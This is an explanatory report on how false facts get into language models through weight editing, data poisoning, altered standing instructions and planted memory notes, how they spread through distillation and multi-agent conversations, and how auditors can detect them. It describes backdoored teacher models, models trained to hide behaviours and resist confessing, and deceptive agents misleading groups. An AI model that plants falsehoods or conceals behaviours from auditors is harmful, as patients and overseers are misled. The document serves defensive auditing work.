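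A second medicine has the key (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the painkiller's because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Its value was (3 − 1, 1 − 2) = (2, −1) before the edit and is still (5 − 3, 1 − 2) = (2, −1) afterwards. But the value for a key between the two, (1, 0), changes from (3, 1) to (5, 1), half as much as the painkiller's value. A reworded question about the painkiller should produce nearly the same key and get nearly the full change. A similar medicine may also get part of the change unintentionally, and an assessor who suspects an edit might notice the damage there.

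Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used this formula to plant false medical facts. (The paper gives C as kkᵀ, where k is the single edited key, but this matrix has no inverse if k contains more than one number. The formula works if C comes from the keys of many different texts, as in the method Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022.) One of their examples is the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which the unaltered model gives as 4,000 mg.

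Researchers tested 1,025 false facts, apparently one at a time, on open-weight models with six to eight billion parameters. Each edit changed about 1.1% of the weights. In a six-billion-parameter model, that is about 66 million weights, roughly the size of one matrix in one layer. The percentage reflects the size of the matrix and doesn't measure how subtle the edit was.

After the edits, the correct completions became less probable and the false ones much more probable, in both the original wording and paraphrases. The falsehoods also affected longer answers. When Han and colleagues inserted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, the model's text mentioned genes, cells and chemotherapy more often. They also report that an inserted false claim persisted after a conversation about other subjects, as any change to the weights would.

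In another test, they wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the United States medical licensing exam and edited them into Llama-3 8B. The edited model gave a different answer from the original model only 36% of the time. An edit can therefore succeed on the statement it targets without changing the answer to an exam question that depends on that statement.

Han and colleagues found no change in the edited models' perplexity and concluded that such attacks are hard to detect. Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict them in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*. They used fine-tuning and editing to create versions of BioGPT, an older biomedical model, that named the wrong drug in answers about breast cancer care. The edited versions wrote text with higher perplexity and lower coherence than the fine-tuned ones, and Das and colleagues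 suggest that editing can produce incoherent answers.

Han's perplexity figure measures performance on unrelated language tasks, which one altered fact would hardly affect, whereas Das and colleagues scored the answers to the questions they had targeted. An edited model may well write oddly only about the edited subject, though this may not hold for newer models.

In the best-known demonstration, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin describe how their company, Mithril Security, edited the open-weight model GPT-J-6B to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the name of the original's developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. According to the AI Incident Database, the page had a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not disclose the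 false answer. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security publicly admitted what it had done.

Huynh and Hardouin's only evidence that the edit was hard to detect is that the altered and original models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on one benchmark, ToxiGen. ToxiGen tests how models handle hateful language, so a false answer about the moon landing could hardly have affected the score. They don't report that anyone used the model believing it was genuine. They were also advertising a forthcoming product for tracing where models come from. They did show that two people with a published method could alter a fact in a model and put that model on a major download site. They acknowledge that the site prevents outsiders from uploading to EleutherAI's real page, so a user who checked the name would have avoided this copy.

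Editing a model changes its weights file, though it leaves no training file. Han and colleagues suggest comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight changes the code. If a downloaded file has the same hash as the developer's original, the assessor can rule out later editing of that file. A mismatch doesn't prove malicious editing, because honest fine-tuning or compression also changes the hash. Comparing hashes also can't show whether insiders at the developer altered the original before publishing it.

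An assessor who has both the original and the suspect model files can subtract one set of weights from the other. If only one matrix in one layer differs, and every row of that difference is a multiple of the same list of numbers, somebody has almost certainly made a rank-one edit. Further training after the edit would change many other weights and obscure the pattern. Han and colleagues also propose keeping a permanent log of every change to a model and running medical tests on each update before anyone accepts it, but they note that nobody has tried this extensively in practice.

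### Changing the standing instructions

Changing the instructions takes the least skill. Anyone with permission to edit them can write the false dose in ordinary language, and it takes effect when the operator deploys the new text. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o recommended the dangerous drug pair 61.2% of the time under harmful instructions, almost exactly as often as after fine-tuning on harmful answers. One older medical model resisted the harmful instructions, but only because it was bad at following instructions in general. Changing the instructions does not alter the weights file, so a matching hash cannot show that the instructions are unchanged.

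*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leading models would refuse such instructions. The researchers told five models to answer health questions incorrectly in an authoritative, scientific tone, then asked each one ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta gave disinformation every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 answers. The false claims included that garlic can replace antibiotics and that HIV spreads through the air. These instructions asked for falsehoods in general, which a model might classify as harmful. An instruction to give a plausible but wrong dose for one medicine could resemble a hospital's own policy, so the 12 refusals or correct answers are weak evidence that models would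 refuse it.

Developers have since replaced all five models. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in November 2025, sending each platform 90 requests for health disinformation (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*). ChatGPT and Claude produced none. Gemini refused all 30 direct requests but complied with 58 of the 60 that used role-play or fiction. Microsoft's Copilot complied with 14 of the 30 direct requests, although it ran GPT-5, which is closely related to the GPT-5.1 that ChatGPT ran. The difference between Copilot and ChatGPT may come from their instructions and filters as much as from their models. All the requests came from users, so the study didn't test how the newer models would respond to an operator who put false claims in the standing instructions.

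In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as business software. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

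xAI didn't name the person or publish the altered text. VentureBeat also quotes a reply in which Grok attributed the change to a rogue employee, but a chatbot's account of its own tampering isn't evidence, because the model can't inspect the company's access logs. There was a precedent for the explanation, though. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls that in February an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee's unapproved change when Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

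Users noticed the May change quickly because it affected conversations that had nothing to do with South Africa. An instruction is precise only if the model applies it where its author intended. An instruction about one painkiller would probably affect far fewer conversations, and a patient who saw the resulting answer would have no reason to find it strange.

An operator can usually find such a change by checking its history of the instruction text, its log of who deployed each version, and the full text that its product sent to the model with a disputed question. That text is the most reliable record because it shows what the model received. Published instructions may differ from it. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI blamed several lines in its instructions. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, pointed out that one of those lines had never appeared in the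 versions xAI had been publishing since May. He recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever the company deploys a new version.

Outsiders often have no published copy of a model's instructions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text and Anthropic with publishing the instructions for its chat product, but found no similar disclosure for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major developer to publish its instructions. xAI may have stopped by then, or he may not have counted its releases. The published instructions are for the developers' own chat products. A hospital or pharmacy that builds on one of their models writes its own instructions, which an assessor has to request.

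### Planting a note in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that try to plant such notes for advertising. They put a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The company needs no access to the model or the user's account.

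Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, one of them a security vendor, and some had used free tools made for the purpose. Microsoft counted attempts, and doesn't say how many assistants saved the note or changed their recommendations afterwards. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported in its own Copilot.

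The requests were also vaguer than a planted false answer. Most were to favour a source, and the most aggressive included whole passages of marketing copy. Someone could try to save a false dose in the assistant's memory the same way, but it would reach only the people who clicked, and only through their own accounts.

Most assistants let users view and delete their saved memories, so checking takes a minute. An assessor should copy a suspicious entry before deleting it, because it may be the only proof that the attempt worked. To find out where the entry came from, an organisation can search its email, chat and web logs for links that open an assistant with a request containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A logged click shows that the user opened the link, but the assistant may not have saved anything. The click may also be too old to find, because the search tool that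 Microsoft recommends goes back at most 30 days and, in Microsoft's own example, the biased advice comes weeks after the click.

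## Working out how far a false answer spreads

An operator who has confirmed that a model gave a false painkiller dose needs to know who else has received it and what other work it has affected. That depends first on where the falsehood is. It may be in the model's weights, the standing instructions, a user's saved memory, a document store (files that a product searches for passages to add to a session) or a single conversation where a user pasted in a wrong figure.

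### Where the falsehood sits

| Where it is | Who meets it | Does a new session clear it? | What removes it | Cases outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Everyone who uses the model or a product built on it | No | Replacing the weights with a clean copy; retraining may repair only the direct answer | *PoisonGPT*, uploaded as a demonstration, with no reported victims |
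| Standing instructions | Everyone who uses that product | No | Restoring the earlier text | Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025 |
| One user's saved memory | That user | No | Deleting the entry | Companies' attempts to plant notes, with unknown effects |
| A document store | Anyone whose question leads the product to that document | No | Deleting or correcting the document and its copies | Chatbots that cited Pravda sites, through live web search |
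| One conversation | The people in that conversation | Yes, unless software saved the text | Starting a new session | Routine, since anyone can paste in a wrong figure |

A false answer can also spread from one of these places to another. For example, a nurse might copy the false dose from a chat into a ward protocol, which the hospital then adds to its document store. Replacing the model would not remove the dose from the protocol, and the new model might repeat it.

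Correct text in the prompt can also hide an error in the weights. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false claims about arson arrests, then put the correct legal distinctions into the prompt. The false claims disappeared from all 12 answers, although the weights had not changed. Similarly, an assistant with the right leaflet in its document store may give the right painkiller dose until its search fails to find the leaflet.

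Churina and colleagues found that false facts planted by further training transferred imperfectly to other languages, so an operator shouldn't assume that speakers of every language get the same wrong answer.

### From the answer to the decision

If a model has been altered to give a false drug dose, many of the people affected will never ask it for the dose. They may instead ask it to write a leaflet for patients going home or to check a prescription. Tian and Rizoiu designed a game called Guess the Capital to test whether a false answer to a direct question predicts wrong decisions.

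They first trained each model on short statements about countries. For some countries they added 1,000 statements that named the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained a control model on the same data in the same order, except that the added statements named the true capital. They needed this control because further training can damage a model even when all the training text is true. In a related run, a Llama model trained only on true statements answered every direct question correctly but gave unusable replies to all 768 prompts for a decision.

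The game uses a board of eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. A fixed program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is among four of the cities. The model doesn't see the whole board. The program then picks the card that best fits the seven answers. For any two cards, exactly one of them is among the four cities in four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer can't change the result. The training text contained nothing about the game.

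The direct test compared the probabilities of the true and the false capital after phrases that call for a capital's name. The table gives the results as percentages, with the control model's figure before the arrow and the altered model's after it.

| Model | False capital more probable in the direct test | Game: picked the false capital | Game: picked the true capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
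| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

The altered models favoured the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct tests, but in the game they picked it only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did. Their overall accuracy in the game fell by 3.3–26.4 points.

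Results from the smallest model help explain the gap. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, the altered model gave the answer that fitted the false capital 42.4% of the time, against about 28% for the controls. The false card beats the true one outright only if at least three of the four separating answers fit it. If the four answers were independent, this would happen 4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 21% of the time in the altered model and about 7% in the controls. The measured rates were 21.3% and 6.9%. The match is this close partly by luck, because the calculation ignores ties and the other six cards, but it suggests that the game filters out a falsehood that the model applies only some of the time.

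A decision that uses a fact once has no such filter. If a pharmacy's software gets the maximum daily dose from the model and multiplies it by the number of days, nearly every false answer will reach the label. So the small increases in the game don't imply that effects elsewhere will be small.

The altered models also made many errors that didn't involve the false capital. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points of accuracy but picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so in most of its extra errors it picked some other city. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the card that fits them best overall may be Madrid. An operator who searches old conversations only for the planted figure could miss these errors.

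### Passing the direct question and still deciding wrongly

Tian and Rizoiu also found the opposite problem. After training on 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models each still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so they would have passed a direct test on those countries. But these cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the larger model. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on an average of only 3 boards at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

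A direct test of this kind records which of two answers is more probable, but not by how much. For the facts that passed in the smallest model, the true capital was about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one in the control, but only 1.16 times as probable in the altered model. With so small a lead, a different wording could easily make the false capital more probable.

Wording also affects whether the model uses the false fact at all. One altered model gave the Chilean peso when asked for the currency of Chile's capital, but when told to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 questions of this type to three altered models, the answer fitted the false city 63 times when the model was told to name the capital first, and once when it was asked for the answer alone. Only four prompts, all to a single model, met the researchers' conditions for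 a strict comparison, so the rates are uncertain. Still, assistants that write out their working may use a false fact in more of their answers than the game suggests.

A small effect on indirect uses can matter more than a large effect on direct answers if the indirect uses are much more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a month ask an assistant for the painkiller dose, and 5,000 ask for leaflets and prescription checks that depend on it. If 98% of the direct answers are false and 4% of the other tasks go wrong, 98 people get a false answer and 200 get a faulty leaflet or check.

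### Why retraining restored the fact but not the decisions

Tian and Rizoiu tried to repair Qwen2.5-1.5B models whose earlier training had replaced every true statement about 11 capitals with a false one. After retraining on true statements, the models favoured the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct tests. But they picked the right card on only 10.8% of boards, compared with 12.5% for random choice. The same models had scored 81.1–93.5% before the retraining.

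Controls that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same retraining. The researchers also gave both groups an equal amount of further training on unrelated text. Compared with this further training, the truthful retraining lowered the altered models' accuracy by 27 to 72 points more than it lowered the controls'.

The direct test and the game require different skills, and the retraining exercised only one of them. The retraining text stated which city was a country's capital, which is close to the task in the direct test, but it gave no practice in deciding whether a capital was in a list of four cities. The retrained models answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and 49.0% of those where it was wrong, so their answers gave the program that picked the card almost no useful information.

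The repaired models picked the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so they had not gone back to the false answers. They also did badly on questions that listed the true and the false capital together, where it makes no difference which of the two a model has learned. Tian and Rizoiu don't establish why the earlier false training made the models lose this skill during the repair while the controls kept it.

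The result comes from three runs of one small model. When the false statements were added alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the retrained models still scored 82.7% in the game, down from 88.8%. In Llama and Gemma, the controls also lost their ability to make the decisions, so the retraining itself may have caused the loss. Even so, an operator who retrains a model should test the tasks people use it for, as well as the corrected fact.

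Waiting for ordinary updates to remove the falsehood is a worse plan. After 2,048 training updates on text that left out the affected countries, altered Qwen models began their answers with the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

### A story that outlasted its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used a false claim that had circulated on Facebook. In January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people, some of whom received only cautions, for a range of offences. They had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

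The researchers trained a small model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. (The model is Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix.) They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They collected 36 answers per condition from three runs, each with 12 requests for summaries, opinions or public briefings.

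Of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected training and 1 of 36 after neutral training. Thirteen of the 15 answered requests that didn't mention arson. The claim was most common in briefings, where it appeared in seven of nine. The overall rate is rough because the three runs varied a lot, from two to eight assertions in 12 answers.

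Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183. Others put the number of people arrested at 13, 18 or 133. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that combined "arrests for arson" with the correct number, 24, led to arrest claims in 58.3% of answers, while passages that combined 183 with wording about charges led to none. A model could likewise fail to reproduce an exact false dose and still describe the painkiller as safe in large amounts.

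The researchers also asked how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, and checked whether the reply would wrongly exceed a threshold of 50 or 100. As training went on, replies of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Many replies changed from 183 to 133, which is still above both thresholds. But neutral training also led to 68 wrong outcomes, so the false posts explain only some of these errors. The posts were real, but all the training took place in the laboratory, and Tian and Rizoiu don't suggest that any public assistant learned from them.

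### How deeply a planted fact holds

The way a falsehood is introduced also affects how widely a model applies it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured what they call belief depth by testing whether a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally like facts it learned normally. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods: persuasive standing instructions, weight editing, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

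Weight editing was the least effective method. The edited models often reproduced one aspect of a claim without applying it elsewhere, which fits the limited effect of Han's edits on exam answers. Models given standing instructions applied the claims in related tasks but often gave up the claims in an argument. Models fine-tuned on invented documents applied most claims widely and defended them.

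One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, where a model would have to apply the temperature unprompted. A second model then generated objections to the claims over four turns, and the fine-tuned models' replies often defended the claims with details from the invented documents used to train them. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, hardly helped. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen model's reasoning included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. A pharmacist who objects to a false dose may therefore get a correction if the dose is in the standing instructions, but a confident defence if the model was trained on enough material supporting it.

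Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues seem to find much more spread than Guess the Capital does, but the two teams planted very different material. Tian and Rizoiu repeated short sentences from a few templates, and their claim that Berlin is the capital of France contradicts a fact every model has learned well. Slocum and colleagues wrote varied documents that explained and supported each claim, and found that this variety was a main reason the claims spread to other tasks. They also counted an answer as affected if it fitted the false version better than the true one, and dropped ambiguous answers. A plausible but incorrect dose, planted through varied supporting documents,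 would probably spread further than the Berlin claim did, though neither team tested this.

### Models made from an altered model

A falsehood in the weights can also persist in models derived from the altered one. Anyone who fine-tunes, compresses or merges an altered model starts from its altered weights. Fine-tuning on other subjects may leave the false dose in place, just as the false capitals remained after training on unrelated text. Compression usually rounds the weights, which shouldn't erase a fact the model has learned strongly. Merging often averages the weights of two models. In the two-number example of a weight edit, averaging the original and edited matrices would give a dose of 6 grams, which neither model produces. A real merged model would more likely output whichever figure ended up more probable. These predictions are based on how weights work, and a developer would have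 to test each derived model to confirm them.

Developers also make models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. If an altered teacher writes answers about painkillers, the false dose appears in the student's training text, where a developer can find it by reading. It is harder to predict what the student inherits when the text never mentions painkillers.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used only clean material to train student models from backdoored teachers, which refused 99–100% of requests containing a trigger. Students trained on text the teacher had written refused about 1% of requests with the trigger, much the same as untouched models. But students trained to match the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token in its replies to ordinary instructions refused 57.5%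 of requests with the trigger on average, and 85.5% in the worst case.

Written text shows only the tokens the teacher produced, while the probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. The trigger in these tests consisted of common words, so parts of it would have occurred in ordinary instructions. Those parts may have made the teacher slightly more likely to refuse, without causing a refusal. A developer with access to all of a teacher's probabilities, as with any open-weight model, therefore runs a greater risk than one who collects only its answers.

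Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on exam questions, to see whether knowledge that needs no trigger would pass to students more easily. Students trained only on number sequences from such a teacher gained an average of 3.2 points on GPQA, a science exam, or about six more right answers out of 198. In a control, a student gained two points from the number sequences of a teacher that had never trained on the exam. The effect was clearer on another exam, ARC-Challenge, where a small Qwen student scored 8.9 points higher with the exam-trained teacher than with the ordinary one. The Gemma students' scores on that exam hardly changed.

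These results support the claim that some knowledge can pass through unrelated text, but they don't show how well a single false dose would. Training on a whole exam changes a teacher model much more broadly than altering one fact does, so the altered fact would presumably leave a much weaker trace in unrelated text.

### Subliminal learning and its conditions

Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea of passing on a trait through number sequences in 2025. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers from its output and trained a student model on the numbers. The student then named owls more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

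Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In the simplest model, the output is the weights multiplied by the input, w·x. If the student has weights w and the teacher has w + d, their outputs on input x differ by d·x. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by η(d·x)x, where η is a small positive number that sets the step size. Multiplying this change by d gives η(d·x)², which can't be negative. So whatever the input is about, the student moves towards the teacher or, if d·x is zero, stays where it is. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for small steps in more complicated models.

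They found no transfer between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights, because otherwise the student's weights won't link the same number patterns to the same preferences.

A shared starting point may not be strictly necessary, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though the effect was much smaller. When the teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of the students ended up favouring the teacher's animal more than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% did, typically by less than one point.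 An operator therefore has much more reason to worry about students built on the same base model as the altered teacher than about other students.

The effect also depends on how a developer trains and uses the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared with some sizes of fine-tuning adapter but not others, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the standing instructions it had seen in training, and in 12.9% without them. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so the paper's title is too strong. Still, the effect is an unreliable way to spread a falsehood, because it weakens when an operator changes the standing instructions.

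The trait in most of these experiments was a preference for an animal, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a conditional rule would transfer. The teacher model answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. After learning from the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French, the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. The student apparently learned from the teacher's probabilities in this test, which would fit the large difference that probabilities made in Mansurov and colleagues' work. None of these studies transferred a specific false fact, such as a wrong dose, and all took place in the laboratory.

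A developer who suspects a teacher model usually doesn't know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose training the same base model separately on several sets of the teacher's output, then looking for a change in the weights that is nearly the same each time. Skills should vary between the sets, so the shared change should reflect a trait that affects everything the teacher writes. Exaggerating that change then makes the model mention the trait openly. The method worked for animal preferences. But the calculation always returns some shared change, so the developer still has to judge whether it means anything.

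### Agents that pass a falsehood on

Some products use several language models, called agents, that exchange messages and combine their work. A false dose from one agent enters another agent's session as text, so a new session for the second agent clears the error unless the system has saved the messages.

In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024), Ju and colleagues placed agents altered to state false facts among unaltered ones. The unaltered agents gave the false facts more often as the conversation went on. The models are now old, but newer tests have had similar results. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent held part of the evidence, and the group had to put the parts together. One deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence was enough to seriously impair the group's answer. Honest agents sometimes kept relaying the false evidence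 after the deceiver had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less sure of the false answer but didn't lead it to the right one.

Removing the altered agent may therefore not be enough, and an operator would also need to clear the messages that the other agents have kept. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that dense connections between agents speed up the exchange of information but also give errors more routes to spread, and that agents may treat agreement as evidence that a claim is correct. If three agents repeat a dose that they all got from a fourth, the operator should count them as one source.

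If all the agents run on the same altered model, each will give the same false dose even without communicating with the others, and a vote among them will confirm it. A model from another developer would be a better check, provided that it isn't derived from the altered one.

These tests of conversing agents were all experiments. Tian and Rizoiu list a multi-agent version of their game as future work, so it remains unclear how often a falsehood that one agent learned in training would change another agent's decisions.

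### Back to the web

People also publish what models write. A parent might post the false dose on a forum, or a health site might fill its pages with the model's answers. Other chatbots can then find those pages through live search. This last step has happened outside the laboratory. In 2020 Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading online sources, though people may have written all of those sources.

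It is harder for a false answer to get back into a model's weights. By the estimates of Graf and colleagues, about 4% of comments on archived pages that have a comment section would survive text extraction and filtering (0.719 × 0.055). If users repeated the false dose in 1,000 such comments, about 40 would reach the next training set. That might be enough to affect a model's answers about a rare drug, but hardly about a common painkiller. A health site's own articles might pass the filters more often than comments, and other sites might copy them.

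Researchers have tested only separate parts of this loop, and none of the experiments described here followed one planted falsehood from a model's answer to the web and into the weights of a later model. An operator can at least check whether false answers have reached the web by searching for their distinctive wording, starting with any pages the organisation has published.

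## Testing a model for planted false answers

A hospital about to give its nurses an AI assistant doesn't know whether anyone has altered the model, or which answers to suspect. Its auditor can first check the model's files, which takes minutes, then question the model, scan its internal activity, and monitor its answers once nurses are using it. The later checks take longer, and each can find alterations that the others miss.

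### Where the files came from

The auditor first confirms who published the model and compares each file's hash with the publisher's. A match rules out changes made to the weights after publication, but an insider could still have altered them before then.

She should do this before loading the model, because opening a tampered file can harm the computer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with the code that runs them. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file that runs as soon as someone loads it. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against such code, but they can't find a false dose, because altered weights are numbers, not code.

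The auditor should also read the standing instructions and search the assistant's document store for false doses.

### Comparing the model with a clean version

If the hashes differ, or the supplier has fine-tuned the model, the auditor can get the original model and ask both the same questions. If 5,000 questions about medicines produce 40 answers that differ in substance, she only has to look up the correct answers to those 40 questions. She should set both models to always pick the most probable word, so that few of the differences are due to chance.

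This comparison misses any falsehood that was already in the original model or that her questions don't cover. Fine-tuning done in good faith may also change hundreds of answers, most of them harmlessly.

An auditor can also compare the models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers as a model processes text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Julian Minder and others had an AI agent compare activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. An auditor using this method might learn that somebody had trained the hospital's model on painkillers when the supplier had mentioned only appointment letters, but she would still have to find out which statement was false.

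### Why ordinary benchmarks pass altered models

A standard medical exam is a poor substitute for these comparisons, because both Alber and colleagues' poisoned models and Han and colleagues' edited models did as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

One planted false answer lowers a model's test score by far less than the score's margin of error. On an exam with 1,000 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2/1,000), so the alteration would have to make the model miss about 25 more questions to lower its score by two standard errors.

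Multiple-choice questions can also hide a false answer. If the model has learned that the maximum dose is 8 grams and the options are 1, 2, 3 and 4 grams, it may pick 4 and be marked correct.

### Direct questions on high-stakes facts

The auditor can instead ask her own questions and check each answer against an outside source. If she picks questions at random, she may need a lot of them. Suppose that 0.1% of the questions nurses could ask get a planted false answer. Each random question then has a 99.9% chance of missing the problem, and the chance that 1,000 questions all miss it is

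0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, she needs enough questions to bring that figure down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994, or about 3,000 questions.

At two minutes per answer, checking them would take 100 hours. She can reduce the work by sampling from the questions nurses actually ask. If 1% of those are about the painkiller dose, about 300 questions give her the same 95% chance.

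Working from a list of high-stakes facts is even more efficient. If the auditor asks for the maximum dose of every medicine the hospital stocks, her list will include the painkiller, and one question will usually expose a false dose that the model gives 98% of the time. If the model gives it only one time in ten, she would need to ask in 29 new sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). She should also ask a random sample of other questions, since a tamperer may have chosen a fact that isn't on her list.

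This arithmetic doesn't help with a backdoor. If none of her questions contain the trigger, they won't activate the backdoor, whether she asks three thousand or three million.

### Rewording, real tasks and automated auditors

The auditor next asks about the same facts in different words and in every language the hospital's patients use. She also has the model write leaflets and check prescriptions, because a model can answer a direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. These tests show which wordings, languages and tasks produce a falsehood, but they cover few new facts.

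When an auditor doesn't know what to look for, she can have an AI agent hold many exploratory conversations with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well this works. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some copies through example conversations and in others through 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all (14 × 2 × 2).

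The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The most useful tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write the openings of many different texts, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format. Most of the improvement came from models trained on documents, where the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time with this tool. Those models had been trained to continue documents about their own behaviour, so they tended to write similar ones. A similar method might reveal a false dose planted through invented articles.

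Models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confession were much harder to audit. The agent's average success rate on them across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Some tools did harm, including one that altered the model's activations to make it more honest. The model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

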